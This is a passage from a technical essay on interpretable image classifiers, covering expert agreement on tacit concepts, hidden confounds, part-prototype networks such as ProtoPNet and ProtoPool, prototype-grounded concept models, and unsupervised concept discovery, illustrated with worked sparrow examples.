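*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that lets experts refine a search by example. It finds images of tissue from past patients whose embeddings are close to that of a new image. The three pathologists who helped design it cared about some patterns that cover a whole image, which they described with words like "silky" and "rosette". They couldn't crop such a pattern out, but they could pick search results that showed it. The tool then averages the embeddings of the chosen images, as in the prototype rule, and searches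 again from that average. Users can also move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands", which shifts the search in the direction of a CAV that the tool has learned from images marked by users.

In two evaluations, the controls made the search results more useful for diagnosis. Pathologists trusted the tool more and preferred it to a conventional one. Their diagnoses were no less accurate, a modest result. The pathologists also used the controls to probe the search algorithm and to tell its mistakes from their own.

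The pathologists kept changing what they wanted the tool to treat as similar. One explained that inflammation might be interesting at one moment and a distraction at the next. This is fine in a search tool because the expert can pick new examples whenever her interest shifts. But a bottleneck applies one definition to every case, so an expert who chooses examples for it has to settle on one meaning until somebody retrains it.

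### Agreement as a check without words

If an expert can't give reasons for her sorting, her colleagues can still sort the same cases, and she can sort them again later, without anyone having to describe anything.

Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart, after seeing each one for half a second. As a group, the readers were about equally accurate both times, rating a random cancer case above a random normal one 73% of the time in the first round and 72% in the second.

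Their ratings of individual images were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The typical reader's agreement with herself was 0.52, and only 13 of the 39 reached 0.6, the usual minimum for a reliable measure. Agreement between readers was 0.31. Individual radiologists are much more consistent when they read mammograms in the normal way.

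When Gandomkar and colleagues averaged all 39 ratings of each mammogram, however, the averages from the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96. The readers seem to share a signal that each of them picks up unreliably. If so, the average of a large panel would define the concept well, while one radiologist's first impressions would not. A lone birder could imitate a panel by sorting her photographs several times and keeping those she always puts in the same pile. This would remove some of her random error, but it wouldn't reduce her bias.

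The ratings were also much better for picking exemplars than for picking contrast cases. The 160 mammograms included equal numbers from four groups, which were cancers, normal images, and two groups from women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Twenty images picked at random would include about five from each group. The 20 that a reader rated most suspicious included, on average, 11 cancers and two normal images. The 20 rated least suspicious included five cancers and four normal images, which is close to a random pick. A radiologist could reasonably choose exemplars from her strongest impressions, but she would need later test results to know which images belong in the contrast set.

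High agreement can also be less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for the level expected by chance and 1 for a perfect match. The network IAIA-BL had a kappa of 0.74 with a radiologist, while earlier studies had found 0.48 to 0.65 between radiologists who judged the edges of masses independently. But IAIA-BL was tested against the same radiologist whose labels it was trained on, so copying that radiologist's habits counted as agreement. The radiologists in the earlier studies had not trained each other, so their scores had no such advantage.

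The EEG raters are a less encouraging example, since any two of them agreed on 52% of recordings on average, for a kappa of 0.42. Barnett and colleagues treated the majority vote as the correct label, but they accept that another group of raters might have voted differently. When they tested the network on recordings from a second hospital, labelled by ten experts, its average score for recognising each pattern fell from 0.91 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. The second hospital's different mix of patterns may explain part of the drop. Several of the ten experts had also helped create the first dataset, so the test is better evidence of how the network handles new patients than of how well it matches the judgement of new experts.

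Experts can also agree and be wrong. All five professional sexers called one female chick a male, because the photograph made her hollow bead look like a bump. We know they were wrong only because a chick's sex doesn't depend on what sexers think. Hatcheries settled disagreements by cutting the bird open, and radiologists can use biopsies. Birders who agree that a sparrow "looks wrong" might have no such test.

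### What the person choosing the examples does not see

Examples include features that the expert ignored when she chose them. Suppose a radiologist picks 20 mammograms that look suspicious to her and 20 that don't. Her hospital has two machines, and 18 of the suspicious images come from the newer one, compared with three of the others, either by chance or because of how the hospital refers patients. A rule based only on the machine would sort 35 of the 40 images as she did. If the tissue pattern she has in mind, as the network's embedding represents it, separates only 32 of them, the network can match her choices better by learning to recognize the machine.

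She is unlikely to notice, because part of her expertise is ignoring differences between machines. The usual checks may not help. She might sort the images the same way a month later, and her colleagues might agree with every choice, because they are all looking at the tissue. Test images from the same hospital would probably have the same imbalance, so the network would do well on those too. This is a realistic worry in medicine. Barnett and colleagues cite earlier models that seemed to perform well but relied on information such as the type of equipment. They also warn that a network could use breast density as a stand-in for the patient's age.

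One precaution is to record the suspected confound for every case and check whether the piles differ in it. Evans and colleagues suspected that radiologists who glimpsed an image might be picking up only how dense the breast was, so they had two other radiologists rate the density of every image. The density ratings had almost no correlation with how abnormal the images looked at a glance (0.02 in the first experiment). But in some of the harder conditions, judging by density alone would have worked nearly as well as the radiologists' own judgements, and the researchers warn that a larger experiment might find a connection. If the machine turned out to be the confound in our example, the radiologist could replace some of her contrast cases with unsuspicious images from the newer machine.

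This depends on somebody thinking of the confound. Marking can catch confounds nobody has thought of, because the penalty in IAIA-BL applies to everything outside the marked area. But it can't remove a confound that lies inside the marks. If the newer machine gives the whole image a finer grain, the edge of the mass has that grain too. In a part-prototype network, people can also look through the finished prototypes and remove the ones that show a confound, if they can recognise it.

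## How does a prototype network learn its own example-based concepts?

In the methods so far, people supplied the examples that define a concept, but a part-prototype network learns them during training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the first such network, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. They trained it on cropped photographs of birds, each labeled only with one of 200 species. It learned 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, each standing for a small piece of a photograph, such as a head or a stripe on a wing.

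An overseer can look at these pieces to see what the network compares a new bird with. Whether they can replace named concepts depends a good deal on how training selects them.

### From patch to species

A CBM usually has one embedding for the whole photograph. ProtoPNet has 49, one for each patch in a 7-by-7 grid. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, so it is a point in the same space as the patches. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance d² to every patch and turns it into a score:

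similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The score is highest when a patch lies on the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. The tiny number ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. A prototype's score therefore measures how good its best match is, but not where in the photograph that match is or how many other patches also match.

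The last step is a weighted sum, as in a CBM. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

The numbers in this small example are invented. There are two species, Savannah sparrow and song sparrow, with two prototypes each. The photograph shows a Savannah sparrow and has only three patches. Each patch's embedding has two numbers: (0.9, 0.2) for the head, (0.3, 0.8) for the breast and (0, 0) for the background. We set ε to 0.0001.

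| Prototype | Position | Closest patch | d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Savannah 2 | (0.3, 0.6) | breast | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Song 1 | (0.5, 0.2) | head | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Song 2 | (0.2, 0.9) | breast | 0.02 | 3.93 |

Savannah sparrow = 4.61 + 3.26 − 0.5 × (1.98 + 3.93) = 4.9

song sparrow = 1.98 + 3.93 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 3.26) = 2.0

We can see why the network gets the species right. The breast is a closer match for the song sparrow, but the head outweighs it. Real explanations have the same form. When Chen and colleagues gave ProtoPNet a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against one prototype of that species and its wing 4.4 against another.

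### How training moves the prototypes

Training first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, with the weights of the last step held fixed. It minimises

classification loss + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two costs matter. To get the cluster cost, we find the smallest d² in each training photograph between any patch and any prototype of the right species, and average over the photographs. The separation cost is the same calculation for prototypes of the wrong species, with a minus sign in front.

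In our example photograph, the head patch and Savannah 1 add 0.01 to the average in the cluster cost, and the breast patch and Song 2 add −0.02 to the separation cost. Training therefore pulls the head patch and Savannah 1 together and pushes the breast patch and Song 2 apart. The weight of −0.5 strengthens that push, because any similarity to Song 2 lowers the score for the correct species.

At this stage a prototype is only a point, and no picture may correspond to it. ProtoPNet solves this by projection, which replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest patch in the training photographs of its species. If the patch nearest to Savannah 2 lies at (0.2, 0.6), the prototype moves there, and its similarity to our bird's breast drops from 3.26 to 3.04. The network can now display the prototype by drawing a box around the part of the training photograph that matches it most strongly.

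Chen and colleagues proved that projection can't change a correct answer if the prototypes move only a little and the top two species' scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per species, though, the gap has to be at least 13.9 points, more than twice what the woodpecker's head contributed. But when Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, measured a related network's accuracy before and after projection, it never changed by more than half a percentage point.

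Finally, training adjusts the weights of the last step, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on reasoning such as "this is a Savannah sparrow because it doesn't look like a song sparrow". If those weights reach zero in our example, the scores become 7.9 and 5.9, and the Savannah sparrow still wins, but now only because it has more evidence in its favour.

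Using prototypes lowered accuracy only slightly, by at most 3.5 percentage points. A single ProtoPNet identified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the birds correctly, depending on the underlying network, while the same networks without prototypes identified between 74.6% and 82.3%. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%. Koh and colleagues' joint CBM got 80.1% with a different underlying network, and it needed attribute labels, which ProtoPNet does not.

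### What the species labels leave undecided

ProtoPNet is structured like a concept bottleneck, since its last step uses only the 2,000 similarity scores. But in a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and training teaches the network to predict them, whereas in ProtoPNet anything that helps to separate the species can become a prototype.

Chen and colleagues found that some prototypes landed on the background, and they suggest removing any prototype whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species. This check should catch leaves and sky, which appear behind many species, but it is less reliable at removing confounds. If only one species in the data is usually photographed over water, the patches nearest to a water prototype will all come from that species, and the check will keep the prototype.

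Each prototype also belongs to one species. Suppose Savannah sparrows and song sparrows both have striped breasts. A CBM can use a single concept, "striped breast", for both. In ProtoPNet, a prototype that captured the stripes of one species would match the other species too, and the separation cost would penalise it. Chen and colleagues intended this because they wanted each prototype to be characteristic of only one species. As a result, training discourages the general concepts that birders use to describe many species.

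The contrast set for every prototype is the other 199 species, which nobody chose with the concept in mind. If we added a species whose head looked much like a Savannah sparrow's and retrained the network, the prototype Savannah 1 might match the wing instead of the head, although Savannah sparrows themselves had not changed.

The prototypes have no names either, so there are no labels to check whether a score, such as the 3.26 for our sparrow's breast, is right.

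A survey of part-prototype networks, *This looks like what?* (2025), lists three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last step is simple, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. The third depends on what the network learns in training, so it has to be tested for each network.

### Sharing prototypes between species

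If every species has ten prototypes of its own, the number of prototypes an overseer has to inspect grows with the number of species. Many of those prototypes will also be near-duplicates. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of the prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, which are both mostly yellow.

Classes can share prototypes in several ways. ProtoPShare starts from a finished ProtoPNet and merges prototypes that behave alike. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, where whether a photograph matches one prototype determines which one the network tries next. One drawback is that the tree can reach an answer entirely by elimination. It might call a bird a sparrow because the bird has no red feathers, long beak or wide wings, which is also true of many other birds.

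ProtoPool, a network by Rymarczyk and colleagues, has a common pool of 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Each species has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with a probability of about 0.005 for every prototype in the pool. Training shifts these probabilities until each slot has nearly all of its probability on one prototype. A penalty keeps a species from filling two slots with the same prototype. Projection then uses the nearest patch from any species that shares the prototype.

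With the same underlying network, ProtoPool got 80.3% of the birds right with 202 prototypes, and ProtoPNet got 79.5% with 1,655. Sharing evidently doesn't have to cost accuracy. (ProtoPool reached 85.5% when its underlying network had first learned from a large collection of wildlife photographs, so that preparation made more difference than the design of the prototypes.)

A shared pool of prototypes is a step towards a common vocabulary. An overseer could look through 202 prototypes in an afternoon, and what she learned about one would apply wherever the network used it. In a version trained on cars, nine car models share a prototype that Rymarczyk and colleagues describe as a convex tailgate. Most of the nine are luxury cars, but one is a Fiat 500, which suggests that the prototype tracks a shape rather than just a type of car. Although the classes share these prototypes, two overseers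 could still interpret the same one differently.

### Several patches for one concept

Prototypes in ProtoPNet and ProtoPool are hard to interpret partly because each is shown as a single patch. A patch with a blue head in it has a colour, a shape and a texture, and the network might match a new bird to it on any of these. Sharing prototypes between species makes this worse, because the patch may come from a different species than the new bird. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows ProtoPool matching the head of a brown thrasher, a brown bird, to the blue head of a barn swallow. It is hard to guess from the one patch what the two have in common.

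The obvious remedy is to show more patches. We could list the ten training patches nearest to a ProtoPNet prototype, but the network doesn't treat them as equivalent. Only one of them is the prototype, and the others match it more or less well. Ma and colleagues therefore changed the geometry. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball with a centre and a radius r, and every patch inside the ball gets the same score:

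similarity = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r² + 1) / (r² + ε))

Here d is the distance from the patch to the centre. (The paper's formula has r where this one has r², which treats r as a squared radius.) Outside the ball, the score falls with distance in the usual way.

In our invented example, suppose Savannah 2 becomes a ball with its centre at (0.3, 0.6) and a radius of 0.25. Our bird's breast is 0.2 from the centre, so it is inside the ball, and its score is 2.83 instead of 3.26. Training patches at (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.7) are also inside and score 2.83. ProtoConcepts can show several training patches for this prototype because all those inside the ball get the same score, which makes them equally good pictures of it.

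Projection is no longer necessary, because the pictures are the training patches that fall inside the ball. But training has to make sure that the ball contains some. The original cluster cost pulls only the nearest prototype of the right species towards each photograph. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to ProtoPool with that rule, only about 50 of the 202 balls contained any patches, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.7% once they removed the empty ones. Pulling the nearest ten prototypes instead left 188 usable balls and an accuracy of 85.2%. A penalty on the squared radius keeps the balls compact.

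The radius sets how broad the concept is. With a starting radius of 4.0, only 61 of the 202 balls had patches in them, and accuracy was 81.5%. Accuracy was 85.2% with a radius of 4.5 and 85.0% with a radius of 5.0, when all 202 balls were in use. Ma and colleagues warn that a ball that is too large can contain patches with quite different meanings. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the radius because it would hardly reveal this problem.

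Seeing several patches can change how we interpret a prototype. Male ruby-throated hummingbirds have a red throat that the females lack. ProtoPNet's explanation for identifying a male included a patch with the red throat, and most people would take the red throat to be the concept. For the same bird, ProtoConcepts showed several patches in which the throat was sometimes red and sometimes grey. The patches all included a grey head and its transition to a white breast. The comparison shows how easily one patch can suggest a concept that further examples would rule out. It doesn't prove that the obvious reading of ProtoPNet's patch was wrong, because the two networks learned their prototypes separately.

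ProtoConcepts was about as accurate as the networks it modified, and in a small user study people understood its explanations better than ProtoPNet's. People still have to work out what the patches share. The ball is also a poor guide to where the concept ends, because a patch just outside it scores almost as high as one inside. To learn whether a grey throat is essential, a birder would need to see some near misses, but ProtoConcepts shows only patches inside the ball.

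### How the designs compare now

The accuracies above come from groups testing their own designs, often with different underlying networks. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, trained three designs on the same network and compared them on four datasets with 22 measures of interpretability. The three were ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, a 2023 design by Meike Nauta and colleagues.

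PIP-Net also shares prototypes between classes, but each prototype is a position in the list of numbers that describes a patch, rather than a stored point. The number at that position is the patch's similarity score for that prototype. The scores for a patch must add up to 1, which encourages each patch to match a single prototype. PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered copies of the same picture and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype even if, say, the colours have shifted. Its last step has no negative weights, so a match can only count in favour of a species.

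| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | one species each | shared | shared |
| Accuracy on birds | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on cars | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Prototypes in the bird model | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Prototypes active in an average bird photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |

PIP-Net was the most accurate on all four datasets. The last row counts the prototypes scoring at least a tenth as high as the best match in the photograph. This count makes ProtoPNet look worse than it is, since most of those prototypes have zero weight for any given species. The share of zero weights that Schlinge and colleagues report implies that about 14 prototypes count towards the score of an average species in both ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. An overseer could check all 14, but the usual explanation shows only the top few.

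These accuracies are lower than the original ones, by 5 to 10 points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool. Schlinge and colleagues think this is most likely because they halved the embedding length to make training more stable. To keep the comparison fair, they also gave PIP-Net a 7-by-7 grid instead of its usual 28-by-28, and it still came first. The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual accuracies.

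The findings about meaning are less encouraging. In all three designs, the same prototype tended to match different parts of the bird in different photographs. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype stood for from one picture, but the guess fell apart when they compared it with the nearest training patches. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, though *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also reports PIP-Net prototypes that mix several concepts. Several patches would help an overseer notice such a mixture, but they can't give the prototype a single meaning if it doesn't have one. (ProtoConcepts, which might have done better here, was not among the designs tested.)

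Sharing prototypes between species also seems to make them match the background more. On the birds, ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped with the background most and ProtoPNet's least. Schlinge and colleagues point out that many species have scenery in common, which makes it a natural shared prototype. ProtoPool tries to prevent this by subtracting a prototype's average similarity across the photograph from its highest, so that a prototype matching everything equally scores zero. But a patch of foliage in one corner would still score well, so the shared prototypes could easily include branches and water.

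Chen and colleagues' method for removing background prototypes from ProtoPNet didn't help much. It removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes but barely changed the overlap with the background. Accuracy fell by a point, which is within the variation between runs.

The prototypes of a species can also collapse onto the same spot. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), they tend to gather at whichever region best separates the classes, and the usual penalties are too weak to keep them apart. An overseer who saw ten matches for a Savannah sparrow might then be counting the same evidence ten times.

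Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, try to prevent this by fixing the prototypes before training starts. Each species gets five directions of its own, at right angles to one another and to those of every other species, and training can move only the patches. The prototypes also compete for each patch, so that one patch can't count fully towards two of them. OPAL got 85.6% of the birds right, compared with 84.2% for the same network without prototypes, and it matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons across five datasets. (Its lead over older prototype designs is harder to judge, because several of their figures match results first reported with other underlying networks.)

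A network can now learn prototypes with little or no loss of accuracy. But OPAL goes back to giving each species its own prototypes, and Carretero and colleagues leave sharing them between species for future work. If two sparrow species have the same striped breast, OPAL has no single prototype for it, and the overseer has to notice that two separate sets of patches show the same feature.

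## Can examples show whether a named concept means what its name says?

Unlike a prototype network, which shows an overseer unnamed examples, a standard CBM names its concepts but gives no examples of them. Suppose a CBM scores a photograph of a sparrow 0.9 for "has stripes". The score may depend on the stripes on the bird's breast or on the reeds behind it, and the overseer would see the same 0.9 in either case. If each named concept came with pictures, she could compare them with the name and might be able to tell which feature the score depends on.

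### How often names mislead

The early evidence of this problem came from heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), the highlighted area for a wing concept covered the entire bird, and the area for "leg color" missed the leg. But the paper warns that these maps may not suit concept bottleneck models.

A more direct test is to hide the part of the image that a concept describes. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a CBM that gave one bird an 86.4% probability of having a gray forehead. When they removed the head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, ran a similar test across the bird dataset by blacking out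 parts of each photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, hiding the part that a concept describes changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. They attribute this to the network inferring, for example, a tail's colour from the body or head.

The problem can also occur when features are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues also made simple pictures in which the shape in one place did not predict the shape in another. The networks learned to identify every shape perfectly, but adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture could still alter their scores drastically.

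High concept accuracy doesn't rule out the problem, and on the birds it is even a reason for suspicion. When Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the labels that Koh and colleagues had assigned to whole species with what annotators had recorded for each photograph, the two agreed only about 82% of the time. A network that scored only what is visible should therefore get roughly 18% of the labels "wrong", but Koh and colleagues' joint model got 3% wrong. The likely explanation is that it recognises the species and fills in the typical attributes. (The 82% is not a strict limit, since only one person annotated each photograph and some made mistakes. But agreement rose only to 84% where the annotators were certain.)

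### A table of pictures and names

Stefano Colamonaco, David Debot and colleagues propose a remedy in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*. A prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) is a CBM that must get its named concepts from pictures. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and nose in a photograph of a face, and blacks out everything else. An encoder then turns each part into an embedding. The prototype selector compares this embedding with those of the learned prototypes and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, much as Snell and colleagues' networks do.

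Each prototype has a row in a concept table, which contains its picture and a probability for every named concept. To score a part, the model computes

probability of a concept = (share of prototype 1 × its probability in the table) + (share of prototype 2 × its probability in the table) + …

and rounds the result to yes or no. The last step uses only these answers to make the final prediction.

In an invented example, a photograph shows a plain-breasted sparrow among reeds, and the segmentation network has left a few reeds in the part that contains the breast. The model has three prototypes, and we round the probabilities in the table to 0 and 1.

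| Picture in the table | Share for this part | "Striped" |
|---|---|---|
| plain breast | 0.45 | 0 |
| streaked breast | 0.30 | 1 |
| reeds | 0.25 | 1 |

The probability of "striped" is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, so the model wrongly answers yes. In a standard CBM, the overseer would see only the wrong answer. Here she can see in the table that the model counts reeds as striped. If she deletes the reed prototype, the other shares grow to 0.60 and 0.40, and the answer changes to no. She could also keep the prototype and change its entry for "striped" to 0, which lowers the probability to 0.30.

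The table in effect defines each concept. If only two prototypes, x₁ and x₂, have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like x₁ or looks like x₂". In our example, "striped" means "looks like the streaked breast or looks like the reeds".

But "looks like" is relative here, because the shares have to add up to 1. A part that resembles none of the pictures still gets its concepts from some of them. The other prototypes therefore act as a contrast set, and deleting one can change what the remaining ones mean. Helpfully, the overseer can see this contrast set, since the table includes the pictures that lack a concept as well as those that show it.

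Two features of the design help keep hidden information out. The first is that scores are rounded to yes or no. A score of 0.95 could give the last step information that 0.55 doesn't, even though both mean "striped", and rounding both to yes removes that difference. These yes-or-no answers, called hard concepts, don't stop every kind of leakage. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a pattern of them can still identify a species if every photograph of that species has the same labels.

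The second feature is re-encoding. A prototype's embedding could contain information that its picture doesn't show, in which case the overseer would be inspecting the wrong thing. So the model turns the embedding into a picture, turns the picture back into an embedding, and uses only the result:

embedding used = encoder(decoder(learned embedding))

The model passes on only what the picture shows. Halfway through training, it replaces each generated picture with the most similar image part from the training data, so the overseer sees real hair and noses instead of blurry reconstructions.

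### What the experiments found

Colamonaco and colleagues tested corrections on pairs of coloured handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and the task is to add them. They deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the training data as 1 and 30% of the 4s as 8. Some prototypes then showed a clear picture of one digit but carried the label of another. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled digits from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. A model trained on clean labels reached 99.2%, so relabelling recovered more than three-quarters of the lost accuracy without retraining.

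That is a good result for a table of 30 prototypes, but the task suits the method unusually well because a wrong label is easier to notice on a digit than on a bird's nape.

The table also helps when a person corrects one concept for a single image. The model can rule out every prototype that conflicts with the correction, which may fix several other concepts at once. In simulations on digits and birds, this worked better than changing one concept at a time. On faces it worked slightly worse, apparently because the concepts there depend less on one another.

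The design also lost some accuracy on faces. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the PGCM's concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for a standard CBM. Its accuracy on the final task, predicting whether a person was labelled young, attractive or male, was 83.0%, compared with 84.0% for the CBM. The two kinds of model were equally accurate on the digits.

More prototypes raise accuracy, but they also give the overseer more to inspect. The face model had 120 prototypes and the bird model 350. A table of the bird model's prototypes against the usual 112 attributes would have 39,200 entries. The overseer could skip most of them by checking only the concepts marked as present, but she would then miss any concepts wrongly marked as absent.

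### What an overseer can verify from the table

Colamonaco and colleagues say in a summary for lay readers that people can directly inspect the model's visual vocabulary and easily correct it. They report no study with people in the main text or the appendix, so the evidence for this is the tables. Some of these are persuasive. For example, the pictures for "brown hair" show several hairstyles, which suggests that hairstyle doesn't matter to the concept.

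The overseer can spot a bad definition from the table more easily than she can confirm a good one. If "striped" has a picture of reeds, something is wrong. But if every picture under "striped" shows stripes, the network may still match new images to them by some other feature. One row of the CelebA table lists "heavy makeup", "no beard" and "pale skin" for a single picture. Even if all three are correct, a new face might match the picture only because the skin is pale, and the model would then report heavy makeup too. If no other row has heavy makeup with darker skin, the overseer can't tell from the table whether "heavy makeup" means anything more than pale skin.

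This is possible because a network still computes whether an image part looks like a prototype. Re-encoding ensures that the information about a prototype comes from its picture, but not that the encoder picks out the features a person would notice. Training pushes the network's measure of similarity toward a person's by penalizing pixel differences between an image part and the prototypes selected for it. Digit images with similar pixels usually look alike to people too, but this doesn't establish whether people and networks agree about similarity in harder cases.

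The protection is much weaker for the birds. The model treats the whole photograph as one part, so it doesn't black out the background. It also works on embeddings from a network that had already learned to identify species, and it reconstructs those embeddings instead of pictures. Re-encoding therefore can't guarantee that the information in a prototype is visible. With 350 prototypes for 200 species, many rows could stand for a species, with its typical attributes listed beside it. An overseer might see a song sparrow labeled "striped breast" and agree with the label without learning whether the network uses the breast.

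PGCMs still need concept labels from people or a vision-language model, though the table helps find incorrect labels. For a tacit concept, an expert would have to label training images before the model could learn any prototypes.

### Tying a concept to a place

Another way to check a concept's name is to see which part of the image its score depends on. If the score for "striped breast" depends only on the breast, reeds elsewhere in the image can't affect it. PGCMs limit the score this way on faces by blacking out the rest of the image, and other methods try to do so without cutting the image up.

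Huang and colleagues borrowed ProtoPNet's design but used the prototypes to predict named concepts instead of species, so an overseer can trace a concept to particular patches. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, gave each named concept one prototype and used CLIP to judge which concepts suit which patches, so they needed no human concept labels. On the birds, the region that most affected a concept's score contained the right body part 72% of the time, compared with 65% and 54% for two earlier models that also used no such labels. When they blacked out the part, the score fell more than in the other two models, but it still kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% and 90%. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits CLIP's biases.

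*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) uses concept names to decide where the evidence for each concept should come from. The model summarises each of 12 body parts separately, and a fixed list restricts "wing colour" to the wing's summary. The model still has to learn where the wing is. Without any marked locations, its attention peaked on or right beside the correct spot 8.0% of the time. Marking the parts on about 27 photographs raised this to 52.8%, and marking them on all 5,394 raised it to 70.4%. Species accuracy was between 86.4% and 88.9% throughout, so it was almost no help in judging whether the evidence for the concepts came from the right place.

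Ramachandram describes the fixed list as a guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker than it seems because the summaries come from a vision transformer, a network that exchanges information between patches as it processes an image. The embedding of a wing patch may therefore already contain information about the head when the model summarises the wing.

Saralajew and colleagues closed this gap with a network in which each embedding depends on a square of only 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace every concept score to the square that produced it. Trained on the species-wide labels, this network found the right area for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. It often used the head to predict the colour or pattern of other parts, because the head is a good clue to the species, which determines all the labels.

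Training the same network on labels for individual photographs raised the figure for body concepts to 46% but lowered it for head concepts to 59%. The figures for tail and leg concepts stayed below 10%. These better labels take more work to produce, because somebody has to examine every photograph instead of describing each species once.

A score that depends on the right part of the image may still not measure the named concept. For example, a score for "striped breast" could depend only on the breast but respond to its colour rather than its stripes. Pictures can help reveal this if the table includes plain breasts of the same colour, so location and examples are most useful together.

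Location checks also require knowing where a concept should appear, and we usually infer that from its name. Ramachandram had to handle 19 attributes of size and shape separately because they belong to no single part. The texture that radiologists seem to pick up when they glance at a mammogram also belongs to no single part. If a birder can say only that a sparrow "looks wrong", nobody knows which part of the photograph to black out.

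## What do models find when concepts are discovered without labels?

The checks in the last section all started from a name, which told the overseer what a concept's pictures ought to show and often where in the image to look. Concept discovery reverses the order. A program finds patterns in the data or in a network's embeddings, and people look at examples afterwards to work out what each pattern is. Nobody has to label 112 attributes, or even think of them. (People usually still label the final answers, such as the species.)

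### Clustering pieces of images

The most direct way to discover concepts is to cut images into segments and cluster them. ACE, a 2019 method, does this for images of one class, clustering segments that have similar embeddings. It then uses CAVs to test which clusters affect the network's answers. DCBM, from 2025, turns such clusters into a bottleneck. Each concept's score measures how well a new image matches the centre of that concept's cluster.

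Each cluster is a concept defined by examples that nobody chose. An overseer might find one cluster full of wings and another full of twigs. Clustering groups items with similar embeddings, whether or not the grouping helps with the task. For example, a large, tidy cluster of sky does little to help a model tell two kinds of sparrow apart.

The mismatch can be large. In *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a baseline classifier on concepts from k-means, a standard clustering method. It identified 6.3% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network. The baseline was their own version of a simple method, so the result is weak evidence of how well DCBM would do, but it shows why they preferred to let the task shape the concepts.

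### Learning the concepts along with the task

The Bottleneck Concept Learner (BotCL) learns concepts and classes together. For birds, it uses 50 prototypes. It compares each prototype with every patch of a photograph, adds up the matches, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 for whether the concept is present. It then predicts the species from a weighted sum of the 50 scores. No prototype is tied to a particular species, so all 200 species share them.

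Several penalties shape the concepts during training. One pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, another makes the patches that match a concept resemble each other, and a third keeps different concepts apart. According to Wang and colleagues, the key is a further loss that compares photographs in pairs. It recodes each score as roughly 1 for present and −1 for absent, and computes

agreement = (concept 1 in photo A × concept 1 in photo B) + (concept 2 in photo A × concept 2 in photo B) + …

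Training raises the agreement between photographs of the same species and lowers it between photographs of different species. With three concepts, two birds with the pattern (1, 1, −1) have an agreement of 3, the maximum. If a third bird has the pattern (−1, 1, 1), its agreement with either of them is −1, which is fine if it belongs to another species.

BotCL classified 74.0% of the birds correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network. On the first 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it got 79.5% right, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary network. It did less well once there were more than 200 classes.

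BotCL's concepts are easiest to judge on handwritten digits, where a version of the model can redraw a digit from its concept scores alone. One concept responded to the lower part of the vertical stroke in a 9. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, the redrawn digit looked like a 0. Another concept responded to the gap in a 7 where one more stroke would close a circle. When they switched that concept off, a circle appeared and the 7 looked more like a 9.

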